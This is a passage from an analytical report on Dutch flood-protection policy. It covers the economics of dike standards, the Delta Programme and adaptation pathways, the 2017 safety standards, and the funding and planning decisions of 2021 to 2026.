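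The discount rate strongly affects when a dike should be raised. In the example above, the dike is due for raising when the flood probability reaches 1 in 1,500. With a discount rate of 7%, it would be due later, at about 1 in 900, and with a rate of 2% it would be due earlier, at about 1 in 2,700. Choosing between these rates means judging how much to do for later generations, which is what had troubled van Dantzig.

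Deaths enter the calculation as part of the damage. Eijgenraam added €5,000 per resident for evacuation, distress and other harm that has no market price. Little of this was for loss of life, because high water on the upper rivers usually gives enough warning for people to leave. He gave no extra weight to a disaster that kills many people at once. If a flood in the example killed 500 people and the government valued each life at €5 million, the damage would rise by half and the acceptable probability would fall by a third. Assumptions about deaths matter most near the coast, where a storm leaves less time to evacuate.

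### The tenfold proposal of 2008

In 2008 a government committee under Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, advised making flood standards at least ten times stricter throughout the country. Later estimates put the cost of the dike works at about €11.5 billion. The committee cited growth in population and wealth since the standards were set. Growth is a sound reason for stricter standards, but at 2% a year the potential damage takes about 115 years to grow tenfold.

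CPB's figures for the rivers already gave reason to doubt that every standard should be made ten times stricter. That would have meant a standard of 1 in 12,500 or 1 in 20,000, depending on the dike ring. Of the 21 rings in the 2005 note, only the Gelderse Vallei and the neighbouring Kromme Rijn needed that much protection by 2015. In the other 19, the new standard would have been stricter than the economic optimum. The figures are a limited test because they exclude the coast and count few deaths.

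Two later analyses covered the whole country. Jarl Kind, an economist at the research institute Deltares, concluded in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (2014) that raising protection standards tenfold everywhere was not efficient. Eijgenraam and several co-authors reached the same conclusion in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014). They recommended higher standards in only three regions: part of the area along the large rivers, the surroundings of Rotterdam, and the south of Flevoland, around the new town of Almere. The government used this work in preparing the standards that took effect in 2017.

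Eijgenraam and his co-authors put the saving at €7.8 billion. This is the difference in cost between two plans, not money returned to the treasury, because the tenfold increase never became law. It also isn't a net gain, because the works that the government did not build would have prevented some damage. Eijgenraam and his co-authors attribute about two-thirds of the larger plan's benefits to the three regions. If the remaining €3.7 billion paid for those benefits, each euro spent there achieved about four times as much as a euro spent elsewhere. The case for concentrating the money in those regions is therefore strong even if the exact saving is uncertain.

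### Dividing money between prevention and damage reduction

Most of CPB's work, like van Dantzig's, leaves out spending that reduces damage once water gets in. A budget should be divided between prevention and damage reduction so that the last euro spent on each reduces the expected loss by the same amount. If the last euro spent on dikes prevents more loss than the last euro spent on shelters, moving money from shelters to dikes lowers the expected loss without raising total spending.

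Expected loss is the probability of a flood times the damage it causes, so halving either one reduces the loss equally. Comparing percentages is therefore enough. If a million euros spent on dikes reduces the probability by 10%, a million spent on flood-proof buildings would have to reduce the damage by at least 10% to be as good.

Han Vrijling, a hydraulic engineer at Delft, and others have argued that in the Netherlands, preventing floods is usually more cost-effective than limiting the damage they cause. For the Gelderse Vallei, CPB estimated that raising the river dike by 75 centimetres would cost about €14 million, including upkeep, and would reduce the expected loss by about 90%. The cost is roughly €50 per resident. Flood-proofing houses could not reduce the damage by nearly as much at that price, because it would require work on every building, while one short dike protects them all.

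The result is different where a long dike protects few people. Raising the dike around the Noordwaard by the same amount would cost about €84 million, or €280,000 per resident, while a flood there would do only about €54 million of material damage. It made more sense to move people or put their houses on higher ground. The Alblasserwaard, east of Rotterdam, is an intermediate case. It has 85 kilometres of expensive dike, and raising it by 75 centimetres would cost about €5,600 per resident. At that price, some ways of limiting flood damage may be competitive with raising the dike.

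Damage reduction can also be the better choice when it is very cheap. An evacuation plan costs little compared with a dike, and it is easier to raise the floor of a new house than of an existing one. Eijgenraam found another cheap option at the Rijnstrangen, the former spillway area on the Rhine, where adapting the existing outlet to let water in as well could quickly add safety at relatively low cost. He also thought that inner dikes could make evacuation easier, though they might worsen flooding in neighbouring rings.

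Good prevention makes further damage reduction less valuable, as van Dantzig's formula already implied. In the 50-year example, halving the damage of a flood would let the government postpone the next dike raising by about 23 years, the time it takes the expected loss to double. The government would keep the dike and still have to raise it eventually.

The comparison depends on dikes being as strong as engineers believe. If piping makes a breach ten times as likely as engineers calculated, the expected loss is ten times as large, and so is the value of every measure that limits the damage. Repairing the weak spot may still be the better use of the money, but only if engineers know where it is, whereas shelters and evacuation plans help wherever the dike breaks.

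## Planning for an uncertain future: the Delta Programme from 2008 to 2020

CPB's best plan for a dike is to raise it moderately every few decades. This depends on somebody noticing when the next raising is due and having the money for it. Dutch history gave little reason to count on either. Specialists knew from 1920 that the dikes in the south-west were too low, but they were still too low in 1953. From 2008 the government tried to prevent such neglect with a law, a special commissioner, a fund and a fixed calendar of reviews.

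### A committee without a flood

The 1953 flood led to the first Delta Committee, and the near-floods of the 1990s led to emergency dike works. No flood or near-flood prompted the Veerman committee, officially the second Delta Committee. The government appointed it in September 2007, more than twelve years after the last evacuation along the rivers.

*Designing a century ahead* (Bloemen, Van Der Steen and Van Der Wal, 2018) describes what prompted the Delta Programme in the absence of a Dutch flood. Bloemen advises the Delta Commissioner, so this is partly an insider's account. By the early 2000s water managers had fallen behind on dike maintenance, and the standards still reflected the population and investments of the early 1960s. The Dutch debate sped up in 2005, when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The finance ministry was asking questions about the budget for water works, and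 the Senate passed a motion calling for a long-term strategy on climate change.

Rivalry between ministries seems to have helped too. Early in 2007, officials working on climate adaptation tried and failed to get €500 million into the negotiations for a new government. The ministry for transport and water, which competed with the planning ministry in this field, then asked for a committee on the future of the coast.

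The committee found that most of the problems from climate change would appear along the rivers, so it widened its task from the coast to the future prosperity of the whole country. The ministry wanted it to look as far ahead as 2200, but the committee feared that such a distant horizon would make the work seem less urgent and might make people less willing to pay for protection now. This fear complicates the idea that accepting a hazard as permanent changes policy.

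In September 2008, the Delta Committee (2008) called the country safe but urged it to start work on the future at once. It recommended a tenfold tightening of standards, which economists later rejected. Because it expected attention to fade quickly, it also proposed a Delta Programme with its own law, director and fund. The House of Representatives adopted the Delta Act unanimously in June 2011, according to Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*, even though the country was still dealing with the financial crisis. The timing of the payments may have made agreement easier. In 2009 the cabinet had promised at least €1 billion a year, but only from 2020, when most of the politicians involved would no longer have to find the money.

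### What each institution guards against

The Delta Act, in force since January 2012, requires every cabinet to draw up a Delta Programme each year and to keep a commissioner and a fund. A government that lost interest in flood protection would have to ask parliament to change the law before it could let the work lapse.

The Delta Commissioner directs the programme and reports on its progress. His seven-year term is two to three times as long as that of the average Dutch government, so he provides continuity when ministers change. According to the English text of the act published in the Delta Programme (2011), he may not hold another post in water management, nature, the environment or spatial quality. This makes it harder for him to favour one of the bodies he has to bring together. The first commissioner, Wim Kuijken, had been the top civil servant in the prime minister's department.

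In a leaked memo, Veerman's committee had spoken of a "Delta Dictator". The actual commissioner has much less power. Provinces, municipalities and water authorities can hold up a policy for years, so he mostly has to persuade them. When they disagree about the facts, he can ask them to agree on a research question and base their talks on the answer.

The fund is meant to stop governments from spending flood money on other things during a run of years without serious floods. It averages more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, and almost 45% of that goes to management, maintenance and overheads, according to the Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act*. That leaves roughly €700 million a year for new investment, so a programme the size of Room for the River would use about three and a half years of that money. Parliament still votes on the budget, so the fund is not fully protected.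 Climate Change Laws of the World's *Delta Act on Water Safety and Fresh Water Supply* records that in 2023 the commissioner doubted whether the fund held enough money for the work up to 2050.

The commissioner's yearly programme goes to parliament in September, on the day the government presents its budget. Because the report is public, it is harder to keep problems secret, as the waterways agency did in 1946 with its finding about the weak dikes in Zeeland. Every six years, a larger review covers whether the main decisions and regional strategies still make sense. This helps prevent work from continuing on outdated assumptions, as it did when Room for the River kept to its original assignment for more than fifteen years. The first review appeared in September 2020 and the second in September 2026.

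An independent evaluation in 2016 found that the law, the programme and the commissioner were working well. It also found that the sense of urgency was fading, as the committee had predicted. Officials felt they had the problem under control, and some questioned spending scarce money on dangers that might never materialise. The reports and funding continued anyway. This is some evidence that the arrangement works, but it was only a few years old by then, whereas the neglect before 1953 lasted for decades.

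### Adaptation pathways and the Maeslant barrier

In 2006 KNMI published new climate scenarios, and planners had to update the strategies they had built on the old ones. The government wanted a planning method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios. Researchers responded by asking how much change the present policy could take before it failed, rather than what the climate would be like in 2050. Haasnoot (2012) describes this limit, the adaptation tipping point, as the magnitude of change at which a strategy can no longer meet its objectives. She and her colleagues turned the idea into a complete planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013).

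The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam is a good example of the method. Its two gates normally stay open so that ships can reach the port.

Planners begin with a measurable objective. For the barrier, it might be that the gates close no more than once a year on average. Every closure blocks shipping and raises the flood risk along the rivers by holding back Rhine water.

Next they look for the conditions under which the present measure fails. The barrier now closes about once every 15 years. If the sea rises by 1 metre and the operators keep the same rule for closing, it will close three times a year, and at 1.5 metres it will close thirty times a year. The increase is roughly exponential, as in Wemelsfelder's tide records. This report's rough interpolation between the first two figures gives one closure a year at a rise of about 70 centimetres.

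Planners use scenarios only after this step, to estimate when the sea might reach that point. Under the Delta Programme's usual scenarios, the barrier would begin to close more than once a year around 2075 at the earliest. With high emissions and a rapid loss of Antarctic ice, this would happen around 2060. If a new scenario appears, planners can change the date without repeating the rest of the analysis.

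They then list the measures that could come next and find the point at which each fails. The operators could close the gates at a higher water level. Raising that level by 20 centimetres would postpone the problem until the sea had risen about another 20 centimetres, which would take 40 years at 5 millimetres a year but only 20 years at 10. But the authorities would have to raise dikes upstream, and land outside the dikes would flood more often. The authorities could also replace the barrier with a new one, or with a permanent dam and locks for ships.

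Planners often draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, with the rise in sea level along one axis. One route goes from a higher closing level to a new barrier and eventually to a dam. Another skips the new barrier, which makes sense if the sea rises fast, because a barrier designed to last a century or two might be useful for only a few decades. A dam is hard to reverse. If all the barriers in the delta stayed shut, the Dutch would also have to pump out the water of the Rhine and the Meuse, about 2,500 cubic metres per second on average, whenever the sea was too high for the rivers to drain into it.

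Finally, planners choose signals that tell them when to prepare the next step, and allow for the time it takes. Large coastal works need about 30 years of planning and construction. The decision must therefore come well before the sea reaches 70 centimetres, and how long before depends on how fast the sea will rise in the meantime:

| Average rise during the 30 years | Total rise while planning and building | Decision due at a sea-level rise of |
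|---|---|---|
| 2 mm a year | 6 cm | 64 cm |
| 5 mm a year | 15 cm | 55 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 30 cm | 40 cm |
| 20 mm a year | 60 cm | 10 cm |

The method is limited because the date by which the government has to decide depends on the climate scenario, even though the barrier fails at the same sea level in every scenario. If the barrier may fail by 2060, the decision is due around 2030, when nobody will know whether the Antarctic ice is going to collapse. Measuring the ice may give an earlier warning than waiting for the sea to rise at the Dutch coast.

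### What it costs to keep options open

Pathways help only if the later steps remain possible. Once a city has grown on both banks of a river, there is hardly any room to widen the river. The Delta Programme therefore reserves land for future river channels and storage areas, where municipalities may not build freely. It also favours measures that are easy to adjust. The programme's *Adaptive delta management* gives the example of sand on the coast, since dredgers can add more, add less or put it elsewhere. Even this has limits, because the coast would need three to four times as much sand as now if the sea rose by 10 millimetres a year, and twenty times as much at 60 millimetres a year.

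Reserving land means forgoing the income from houses or businesses that could have been built on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a site empty costs €1 million a year in lost income, and that removing buildings from it in 40 years would cost €200 million. At CPB's discount rate of 4%, the lost income is worth €20 million today and the avoided demolition €40 million, so the reservation is worthwhile only if the chance of needing the land is at least about one in two. At a rate of 2%, the threshold is about 31%. It is therefore much easier to justify reserving cheap farmland than the edge of a growing city, although building on the city's edge would do the most to prevent the land from being used later. Planners can also release the land early if the need disappears, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

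Bloemen and colleagues present the river channel at Nijmegen as a success for this way of thinking, because the government dug it long before climate change would have required it. But the government could have kept the option open without using it immediately, by leaving the land at Lent free and moving the dike later, as CPB suggested.

### Late signals and excuses for delay

Restemeyer, van den Brink and Woltjer (2016), in *Between adaptability and the urge to control*, followed planners in the Rotterdam region as they put adaptive delta management into practice. They interviewed ten people involved and sat in on meetings in 2013 and 2014. They mainly criticised the programme for still lacking a monitoring system to show when to change course.

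For the rivers, it was also unclear what to monitor. The sea rises gradually, but a river can be high one winter and low for the next ten. The programme gave up on finding a signal and instead planned for fixed Rhine flows of 17,000 cubic metres per second in 2050 and 18,000 in 2100. Restemeyer and colleagues object that this is the old approach of predicting and controlling. A member of the commissioner's staff admitted to them that fixing the flows contradicted the idea of flexibility.

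Fixing the flow still seems sensible. KNMI expects flows like those of 1993 and 1995 to have a yearly probability of about 3% by 2050, three times today's. Even at 3%, the chance of seeing none in thirty years is 0.97³⁰, or 40%, so the Dutch could wait a generation without seeing any signal that the danger had tripled. Bloemen and colleagues say that adaptive plans work best for dangers that grow along a visible trend, and that it is usually better to build in a margin from the start for dangers that appear only in rare events.

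The planners near Rotterdam looked for tipping points and found none. Under the programme's scenarios, the existing dikes and barriers would still suffice in 2100 if engineers kept improving and eventually replacing them. Faster climate change would only bring the work forward. This result depended partly on the national staff's decision not to design for the most extreme scenarios, and partly on what people could handle in practice. One adviser said of the regional teams that "thinking in four scenarios was too difficult for people," and most of them worked out only the worst of the four in full.

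The Rotterdam planners looked ahead to 2100 and expected the work to continue after that, yet they chose mostly higher dikes and better barriers. Their plan is further evidence that accepting a permanent hazard does not lead away from dikes.

Others suspect that "adaptive" has become a euphemism for waiting. *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* argues that the first six-yearly review barely changed the guidance up to 2050, although researchers had by then published much higher projections of sea-level rise. The coastal plans did not include adapting vulnerable areas to flooding or moving people inland.

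The programme had noticed the new projections, however. The expert group it had set up to watch for signals warned that the sea might rise faster than the plan allowed for, and the programme commissioned a study of the consequences. The study concluded that the strategy would be adequate until about 2050 but might reach its limits after that. It was therefore reasonable to leave the measures for the period before 2050 unchanged. Doing so would become an excuse for delay if the government also failed to prepare projects that take thirty years to carry out, such as replacing the Maeslant barrier. The programme also holds a review every six years, whether or not anyone has raised an alarm.

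### The standards of 2017

The standards in force since 2017 limit the probability of a flood, not just of high water, so piping and other weaknesses in a dike now matter as well as its height. The calculation starts from the rule that nobody living behind a dike may face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

If p is the yearly probability of a flood, m the share of the people present who would die in it, and f the share who leave in time, the requirement is

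p·m·(1 − f) ≤ 1/100,000.

Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people who stayed. If nobody could leave in time, the dike would need a flood probability of at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If half the residents could leave, 1 in 500 would be enough, and if 90% could leave, 1 in 100 would be enough.

This minimum partly settles the conflict between efficiency and equal treatment that CPB had described to parliament. Cost-benefit analysis can justify a standard stricter than the minimum, but not a weaker one. CPB had calculated that a flood probability of about 1 in 50 was justified for the old Noordwaard. The new rule would allow that only if a flood killed fewer than 1 in 2,000 residents.

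The minimum alone is not enough, because it counts a thousand separate deaths the same as a thousand deaths in one night. If each of the nine million people in the flood-prone area faced the maximum risk, an average of 90 would die each year, the same toll as a disaster on the scale of 1953 every twenty years. The government therefore sets stricter standards where a flood could kill many people at once, cause great economic damage or disable infrastructure of national importance. In 2012, the responsible state secretary had accepted the calculations of Eijgenraam and colleagues as a basis for the economic part.

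All primary flood defences must meet their standards by 1 January 2050. The government chose this date because its calculations included expected population and economic growth up to 2050. Including this growth postpones the problem CPB had found with fixed probabilities. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat must also evaluate the standards every 12 years. The first evaluation supported most of them, but it led the ministry to propose looser ones for several stretches. The standard for one stretch, on the island of Terschelling, would go from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. The original calculation had underestimated how many islanders could reach a safe place in time. Newer flood simulations also showed fewer deaths in some areas.

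### Multi-layer safety

Dikes and river widening form the first layer of what the Dutch call multi-layer safety. The second is planning and construction that limit flood damage, for example by raising houses, using water-resistant materials or keeping vulnerable land uses out of low-lying areas. The third is emergency response, including evacuation. The government later added recovery as a fourth layer and public awareness as a "layer zero".

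These measures were not new, but the Delta Programme asked planners to consider them together wherever they drew up a strategy. For Bloemen and colleagues, the third layer matters partly as a symbol, because including it in official policy means acknowledging that a flood can happen. In practice, prevention has remained dominant. Around Rotterdam, planners thought that limiting the damage was promising only on land outside the dikes and on the Island of Dordrecht. Most of the region lies below sea level and would fill up quickly, leaving little time to escape. Historic buildings on the island stand so close to parts of the dike that strengthening it is difficult, so the city had already begun to look for alternatives.

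The second layer also requires different people to act. A water authority can strengthen a dike itself, but it can't decide where a municipality builds or how a homeowner designs a ground floor. Bergsma (2016) argues in *Changed knowledge requirements for spatial flood governance* that adding such measures to a policy built around prevention has major implications for how the Dutch organise flood policy.

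Critics add that the second and third layers have had neither the money nor the legal force of the first. A dike has a legal standard, a deadline and a fund, but there is no comparable legal standard for how well an area must limit damage or evacuate. Rijksfinanciën's *Water Fund*, a breakdown of the Delta Fund's spending in 2017, lists €458 million for investments in flood safety and €11 million for fresh water, but has no separate budget article for damage-limiting land use or crisis management. Other budgets pay for some of that work, so the funding gap is smaller than it appears.

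The best argument for this imbalance is that prevention usually provides more safety for the same money, as CPB found for the Gelderse Vallei. The ministry still calls prevention the policy's most important pillar, and says the method for setting dike standards already accounts for the potential costs of the other layers. The water authorities support the method but have asked for more investment in the other layers, because a dike can fail however strict its standard.

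They can also argue from the standards themselves. The legal minimum depends on how many people can reach safety in time, so a dike may be weaker where officials expect evacuation to go well. On the Wadden Islands, which include Terschelling, local plans show that there are enough places to shelter. But those places have to stay open, people have to know where they are, and someone has to give the warning in time. If the share of people who can escape falls from 90% to 50%, the risk of death becomes five times as high, even though the dike still meets its standard.

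## From the 2021 flood to the 2026 review: how far policy has moved

In July 2021, two days of extreme rain fell on the Ardennes, the Eifel and the hills of southern Limburg. The resulting floods killed more than 180 people in Germany and about 40 in Belgium. Nobody died in the Netherlands, but the Geul, a small tributary of the Meuse, flooded the centre of Valkenburg, and the damage in Limburg came to hundreds of millions of euros.

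In 2021, the embankments and widening works built along the Meuse since 1995 prevented much of the harm that a similar flow had done in 1993. Most of the damage came from tributaries such as the Geul, which rise within hours of a cloudburst and have no large dikes.

### What officials learned from Limburg

After the 2021 flood, the government set up a policy group on high water, the Beleidstafel wateroverlast en hoogwater. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat cites the group's final advice when it explains the recovery and awareness layers of multi-layer safety. Neither layer would have stopped the Geul from flooding Valkenburg. Recovery means rebuilding a flooded area so it copes better with the next extreme weather, and awareness means residents and businesses know what heavy rain can do to them.

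The ministry also wants a sharper line between flood safety, where people may die, and *wateroverlast* (water nuisance), where the damage can be considerable but deaths are very unlikely. It argues that nuisance should be handled more through the other layers, and that other authorities are responsible for it. This could change a good deal in Limburg, where the ministry has recalculated the standards for 46 stretches of dike in the Meuse valley. At least 22 can stay as they are. The ministry sees no realistic chance of deaths behind many of the others, so it questions whether those should count as primary flood defences.

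The national dike programme exists to bring primary defences up to standard, so a dike that lost its primary status would fall outside the programme's goal. More emphasis on the other layers could then mean less help from the programme for some places in Limburg. The ministry has not decided this yet. It has promised to work out a solution with the regional authorities, and plans to put the new criteria in the National Water Programme for 2028 to 2033.

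The flood also dug holes up to 16 metres deep in the bed of the Meuse where the river forms the Belgian border, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter to parliament of 10 July. Every later high water can dig new holes, which may expose cables and pipes or undermine dikes and banks. The Meuse receives hardly any sand or gravel from upstream, so its bed wears away quickly. The government will start by adding sediment, and is studying whether widening the river could weaken the current.

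### A slow dike programme and looser standards

In January 2026 Robert Tieman, then the infrastructure minister, wrote to parliament that prevention "is and remains" the main pillar of flood policy. He also reported that, after ten years of work, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that need strengthening by 2050 met the standard.

That is 23 kilometres a year. To finish the remaining 1,170 kilometres in 24 years, builders would have to complete about 49 a year, more than twice as many. At the old pace, they would finish around 2077. The comparison is a little unfair to a young programme, because engineers spend years planning a dike before any of it counts as finished. But Tieman also told parliament that projects had missed milestones and that costs were rising faster than inflation. The total length that needs work is also uncertain. In its outline of the 2025 programme, Deltaprogramma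 had put it at 1,500 kilometres and warned that another 500 might be added.

The state and the water authorities have agreed on stronger central direction, clearer agreements at the start of each project and a better division of the risks. The ministry also plans to relax several standards, following the first twelve-yearly evaluation. Besides the stretch on Terschelling that would go from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100, these include:

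| Dike | Present standard per year | Planned standard | Effect on the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiermonnikoog, both stretches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Most of the planned strengthening falls away |
| Ameland, one stretch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | Recently strengthened, so the work will last longer |
| Vlieland, one stretch | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 | Recently strengthened, so the work will last longer |
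| Texel, two stretches | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000 | Future work may shrink |
| Waal, two stretches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Finished or under way, so the work will last longer |

On the other islands, as on Terschelling, the main reason is that more people can reach safety in time than officials had assumed. Along the Hollandse IJssel, where one stretch would go from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000, the storm surge barrier now closes more reliably and newer flood simulations give different results.

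The minimum standard limits p·m·(1 − f), the yearly chance that a person at a given spot dies in a flood. If p rises tenfold, as on Schiermonnikoog, and floods remain as deadly for the people they catch, a flood can catch only a tenth as many people under the same limit. If officials had assumed that half the residents would reach safety, they would now have to assume 95%. These shares are invented, and the legal standards move in steps of roughly a factor of three, so the real change in the assumption may be smaller or larger.

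Schiermonnikoog is the clearest Dutch case of damage reduction replacing dike strengthening. The ministry expects to cancel most of a strengthening project because the islanders can shelter. But the shelters were already there, and the money saved will go to dikes elsewhere. Tieman argued that the country can't afford unnecessarily strict standards while other dikes urgently need the money. Officials in the north had asked for a separate standard for the islands. He refused because he wanted the same method everywhere, but promised that the government would help work out a fuller safety strategy for them.

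### Room for the River 2.0

The successor to the first river-widening programme began on 3 April 2025. The most urgent problem it faces is the sinking river bed. According to the ministry's earlier *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), dated 22 June, parts of the Waal's bed have worn down by 1.5 to 2 metres in recent decades because groynes and dikes hold the river in place, so the current digs downwards. The lower bed makes dry summers worse for shipping, farming and the freshwater supply.

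Six of the eight summers from 2018 onwards were dry. The 2018 drought alone cost inland shipping an estimated €295 million and farming between €560 million and €1.9 billion. Nobody knows how much of the farming loss came from the sinking riverbed.

Researchers compared two remedies for the erosion of the Waal's bed. Engineers could keep adding sediment indefinitely, or they could add sediment and also dig channels beside the main one. At high water, these channels take part of the flow, which slows the water in the main channel so that it erodes less of the bed. Engineers also narrow the main channel slightly, which keeps the water level up when the river is low and sends more water towards the IJssel. The researchers preferred the combination because sediment alone would not do enough for shipping, nature or freshwater supply.

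In July 2026 the cabinet chose the extra channels, between the point where the Rhine divides and Zaltbommel, a town on the lower Waal. Building everything proposed for the river beds would cost about €2.5 billion. A hundred years of upkeep would bring the total to €4 to €5 billion, which puts maintenance at about €15 to €25 million a year.

The government has €802 million for this until 2039, with €702 million from the Delta Fund and €100 million from the transport budget. This covers about a third of the building cost, so the government will start with the middle part of the Waal, where a partial system is already useful. It will also begin adding sediment soon so that the bed doesn't sink further in the meantime. From 2040 it intends to reserve about €80 million a year. If all of that went into finishing the works, covering the missing €1.7 billion would take another 21 years, until about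 2060. Later cabinets will decide whether to continue.

This phased approach is adaptive delta management in practice. The reviewers were unsure how well the channels would work, but advised the government to start and learn from the first stretch. The programme is weaker evidence of a turn away from dikes. The channels will lower flood levels, but the programme's first decision was mainly about low water, and the government would have had good reason to repair the river bed even without the idea of living with water.

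### The land the cabinet reserved in December 2026

The programme's second decision, on land behind the dikes for extreme flows, followed on 4 December, when Vincent Karremans, Tieman's successor, told parliament that the cabinet had chosen the general locations. They will go into the draft National Water Programme, which he planned to send to parliament on 21 December, according to his letter, *Ruimte voor de Rivier 2.0* (2026), copied on 1848.nl, a site that tracks parliamentary papers.

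*Bouwverbod langs rivieren op acht nieuwe plekken* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that in a few years it will be illegal to build new housing estates or large business parks in eight new areas along the Meuse, the Waal and the IJssel. An existing area near Wijchen will also be enlarged. People who already live or work in these areas can stay. The cabinet also lifted restrictions at Keent, Hedel and Drongelen that had turned out to be unnecessary.

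One of the new areas is near Ooij, in the polder where residents fought off emergency storage twenty years earlier. The Waal has a bottleneck in the bend there, so at extreme flows too little water can enter the river, which upsets the agreed division of the Rhine between its branches. Before the decision, the proposal was to keep 100 to 150 hectares free, possibly for a high-water channel, according to Gelderland Magazine's *Waal bij Ooij* (2026). Earlier works had already used much of the room in the floodplain. The other option was to raise the dikes further.

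A channel passes water on, so it needs far less land than storage does, and residents elsewhere in the polder would keep their protection. The cabinet also hasn't decided to dig anything. Along the Meuse, the reservations are a precaution for widening that may become necessary after 2050, and the regional authorities support them, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Partners Deltaprogramma Maas steunen voorstel Ruimte voor de Rivier 2.0* (2026). Keeping land free is much easier to agree on than building a channel, so opposition may return when someone proposes one.

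Once officials have drawn the exact boundaries, the government will put the reservations in the decree that also contains the dike standards. River widening will then have firm legal backing, at least in these places. The government's new national planning strategy, *Nota Ruimte* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), covers building elsewhere behind the dikes. It makes water and soil the starting point for all land-use decisions. It also names ten new sites for large-scale housing. The strategy binds the central government but only gives direction to provinces and municipalities, which make many of the decisions about where and how to build.

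### "From makeable to resilient"

The Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the cabinet the results of the second six-yearly review on 7 September 2026. The results became the basis of the Delta Programme 2027, which appeared with the national budget on 15 September under the motto *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar* ("From makeable to resilient"). *Maakbaar* describes something that people can shape as they like.

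Verdaas said that continuing on the present course was not an option. He said the country would not manage "with technology alone" and would have to live differently in the delta, as Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) reports. Farmers will have to accept salt in some places and change what they grow. Households should expect wet feet and flooded cellars more often.

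He also called for a great deal of technology, and said the government should begin preparing new Delta Works, including a replacement for the Maeslant barrier. To pump out surplus water as the sea rises, it needs large new pumps at IJmuiden, west of Amsterdam, and later at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea. The IJmuiden pumps would cost about €2 billion and help protect some four million people, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*.

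The motto fits some parts of the programme much better than others. For flood safety, the Nationaal Deltaprogramma lists dike strengthening nationwide, sand for the coast, preparations for the end of the storm surge barriers' service lives, and land for future strengthening. Its goal is to give everyone behind the dikes the minimum level of protection by 2050. The larger changes in how people live concern drought, salt and heavy rain. Planners want to store more water in the regions, decide who gets water in a shortage, and adapt towns to cloudbursts.

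An important exception is the programme's aim for hospitals, power supplies and other vital services to withstand floods as well as extreme weather by 2050. It calls on the central government to ensure this. That would limit the harm from a dike breach, whatever caused it. Dikes already have concrete goals and lasting funding, but according to the programme, governments still have to set such goals and find such funding for climate adaptation.

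The summary of the review by Deltaprogramma (2026) is headed "From 'fighting against' to 'living with' water", but the text below the heading is more modest and presents living with water alongside the fight against high water.

### Where the money goes

The budgets don't divide neatly into prevention and resilience, but the available sums are far enough apart to compare.

| Purpose | Amount | Period |
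|---|---|---|
| Dike strengthening programme | €14 to €23 billion | Up to 2050 |
| Room for the River 2.0 | €802 million, then about €80 million a year | Up to 2039, then from 2040 |
| Fresh water measures by all authorities | €800 million | 2021 to 2027 |
| Limiting flood damage behind the dikes | No comparable national total | |

Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* attributes the first figure to the province of Zuid-Holland. If the government keeps to its plans, Room for the River 2.0 will receive about €1.7 billion by the end of 2050. The dikes would need eight to fourteen times as much. This comparison overstates spending on river widening, since much of the €1.7 billion serves shipping and fresh water. In its outline of the 2026 programme, Deltaprogramma treats widening as something authorities can connect to the dike works.

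Government budgets understate the scale of damage reduction because private parties bear some of the cost. A building ban may cost a landowner a lot, though it costs the treasury little, and the buyer of a new house pays for its raised floor.

Even the dikes are underfunded. Zuid-Holland estimates that everything the Delta Fund is meant to pay for up to 2050 will cost about €40 billion, of which €28 billion is available. The size of the €12 billion shortfall depends heavily on the cost of the dikes, for which the high estimate is €9 billion above the low one. A province that wants more money has an interest in a large figure, but the cabinet also accepted that pressure on the fund would grow, in its response to the previous programme, published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). It also announced a study of how to pay for the work in the long term.

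Verdaas wants annual spending on flood defences, fresh water and adaptation to rise from about 1% of gross domestic product, or just over €11 billion, to at least 2%. Even then, he expects the country to suffer some damage. Doubling this spending would take another €11 billion a year, far more than the Delta Fund's average annual shortfall of €0.5 billion. A cabinet decision alone would not be enough, because most of the current money comes from bodies outside the fund, such as the water authorities and municipalities.

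The cabinet's recent choices favour maintenance. In October 2026 it announced an extra €18 billion in total for maintaining and renewing roads, bridges, railways and the water system, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet en regio geven verdere invulling aan prioritering* (2026). That could cover part of the Delta Fund's shortfall, depending on how much goes to water and how much of it Zuid-Holland had already counted. Westerwolde Actueel's *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027* (2026) reports the province's finding that the cabinet attached great importance to flood safety in the 2027 budget but made less money available in the longer term for climate adaptation, fresh water and integrated water policy. If Groningen is right, the budget moved away from resilience in the same month that the Delta Programme adopted resilience as a motto.

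So far, the Dutch have added resilience to prevention, and with much less money. Schiermonnikoog is a real case of resilience replacing prevention, but a small one. Dutch policy has moved further towards accommodation for drought, salt and cloudbursts, which nothing like a dike could keep out at a reasonable price. Officials regard all of these hazards as permanent, and they expect high water to get worse too. Differences in the cost of prevention explain the division of effort in 2026 better than any change in how long the Dutch expect the danger to last.

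## Flood policy in the United States, Britain and Bangladesh

In 2005 the Dutch government dropped its plan to flood inhabited land in an emergency. In the United States, the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds most federal flood works, has had the legal power to do this since 1928 and used it in Missouri in 2011. The United States, Britain and Bangladesh have all had to choose between building barriers, making room for water and limiting the damage. Their records help show how much of the Dutch experience is unique to the Netherlands.

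### Levees only, and the floodways after 1927

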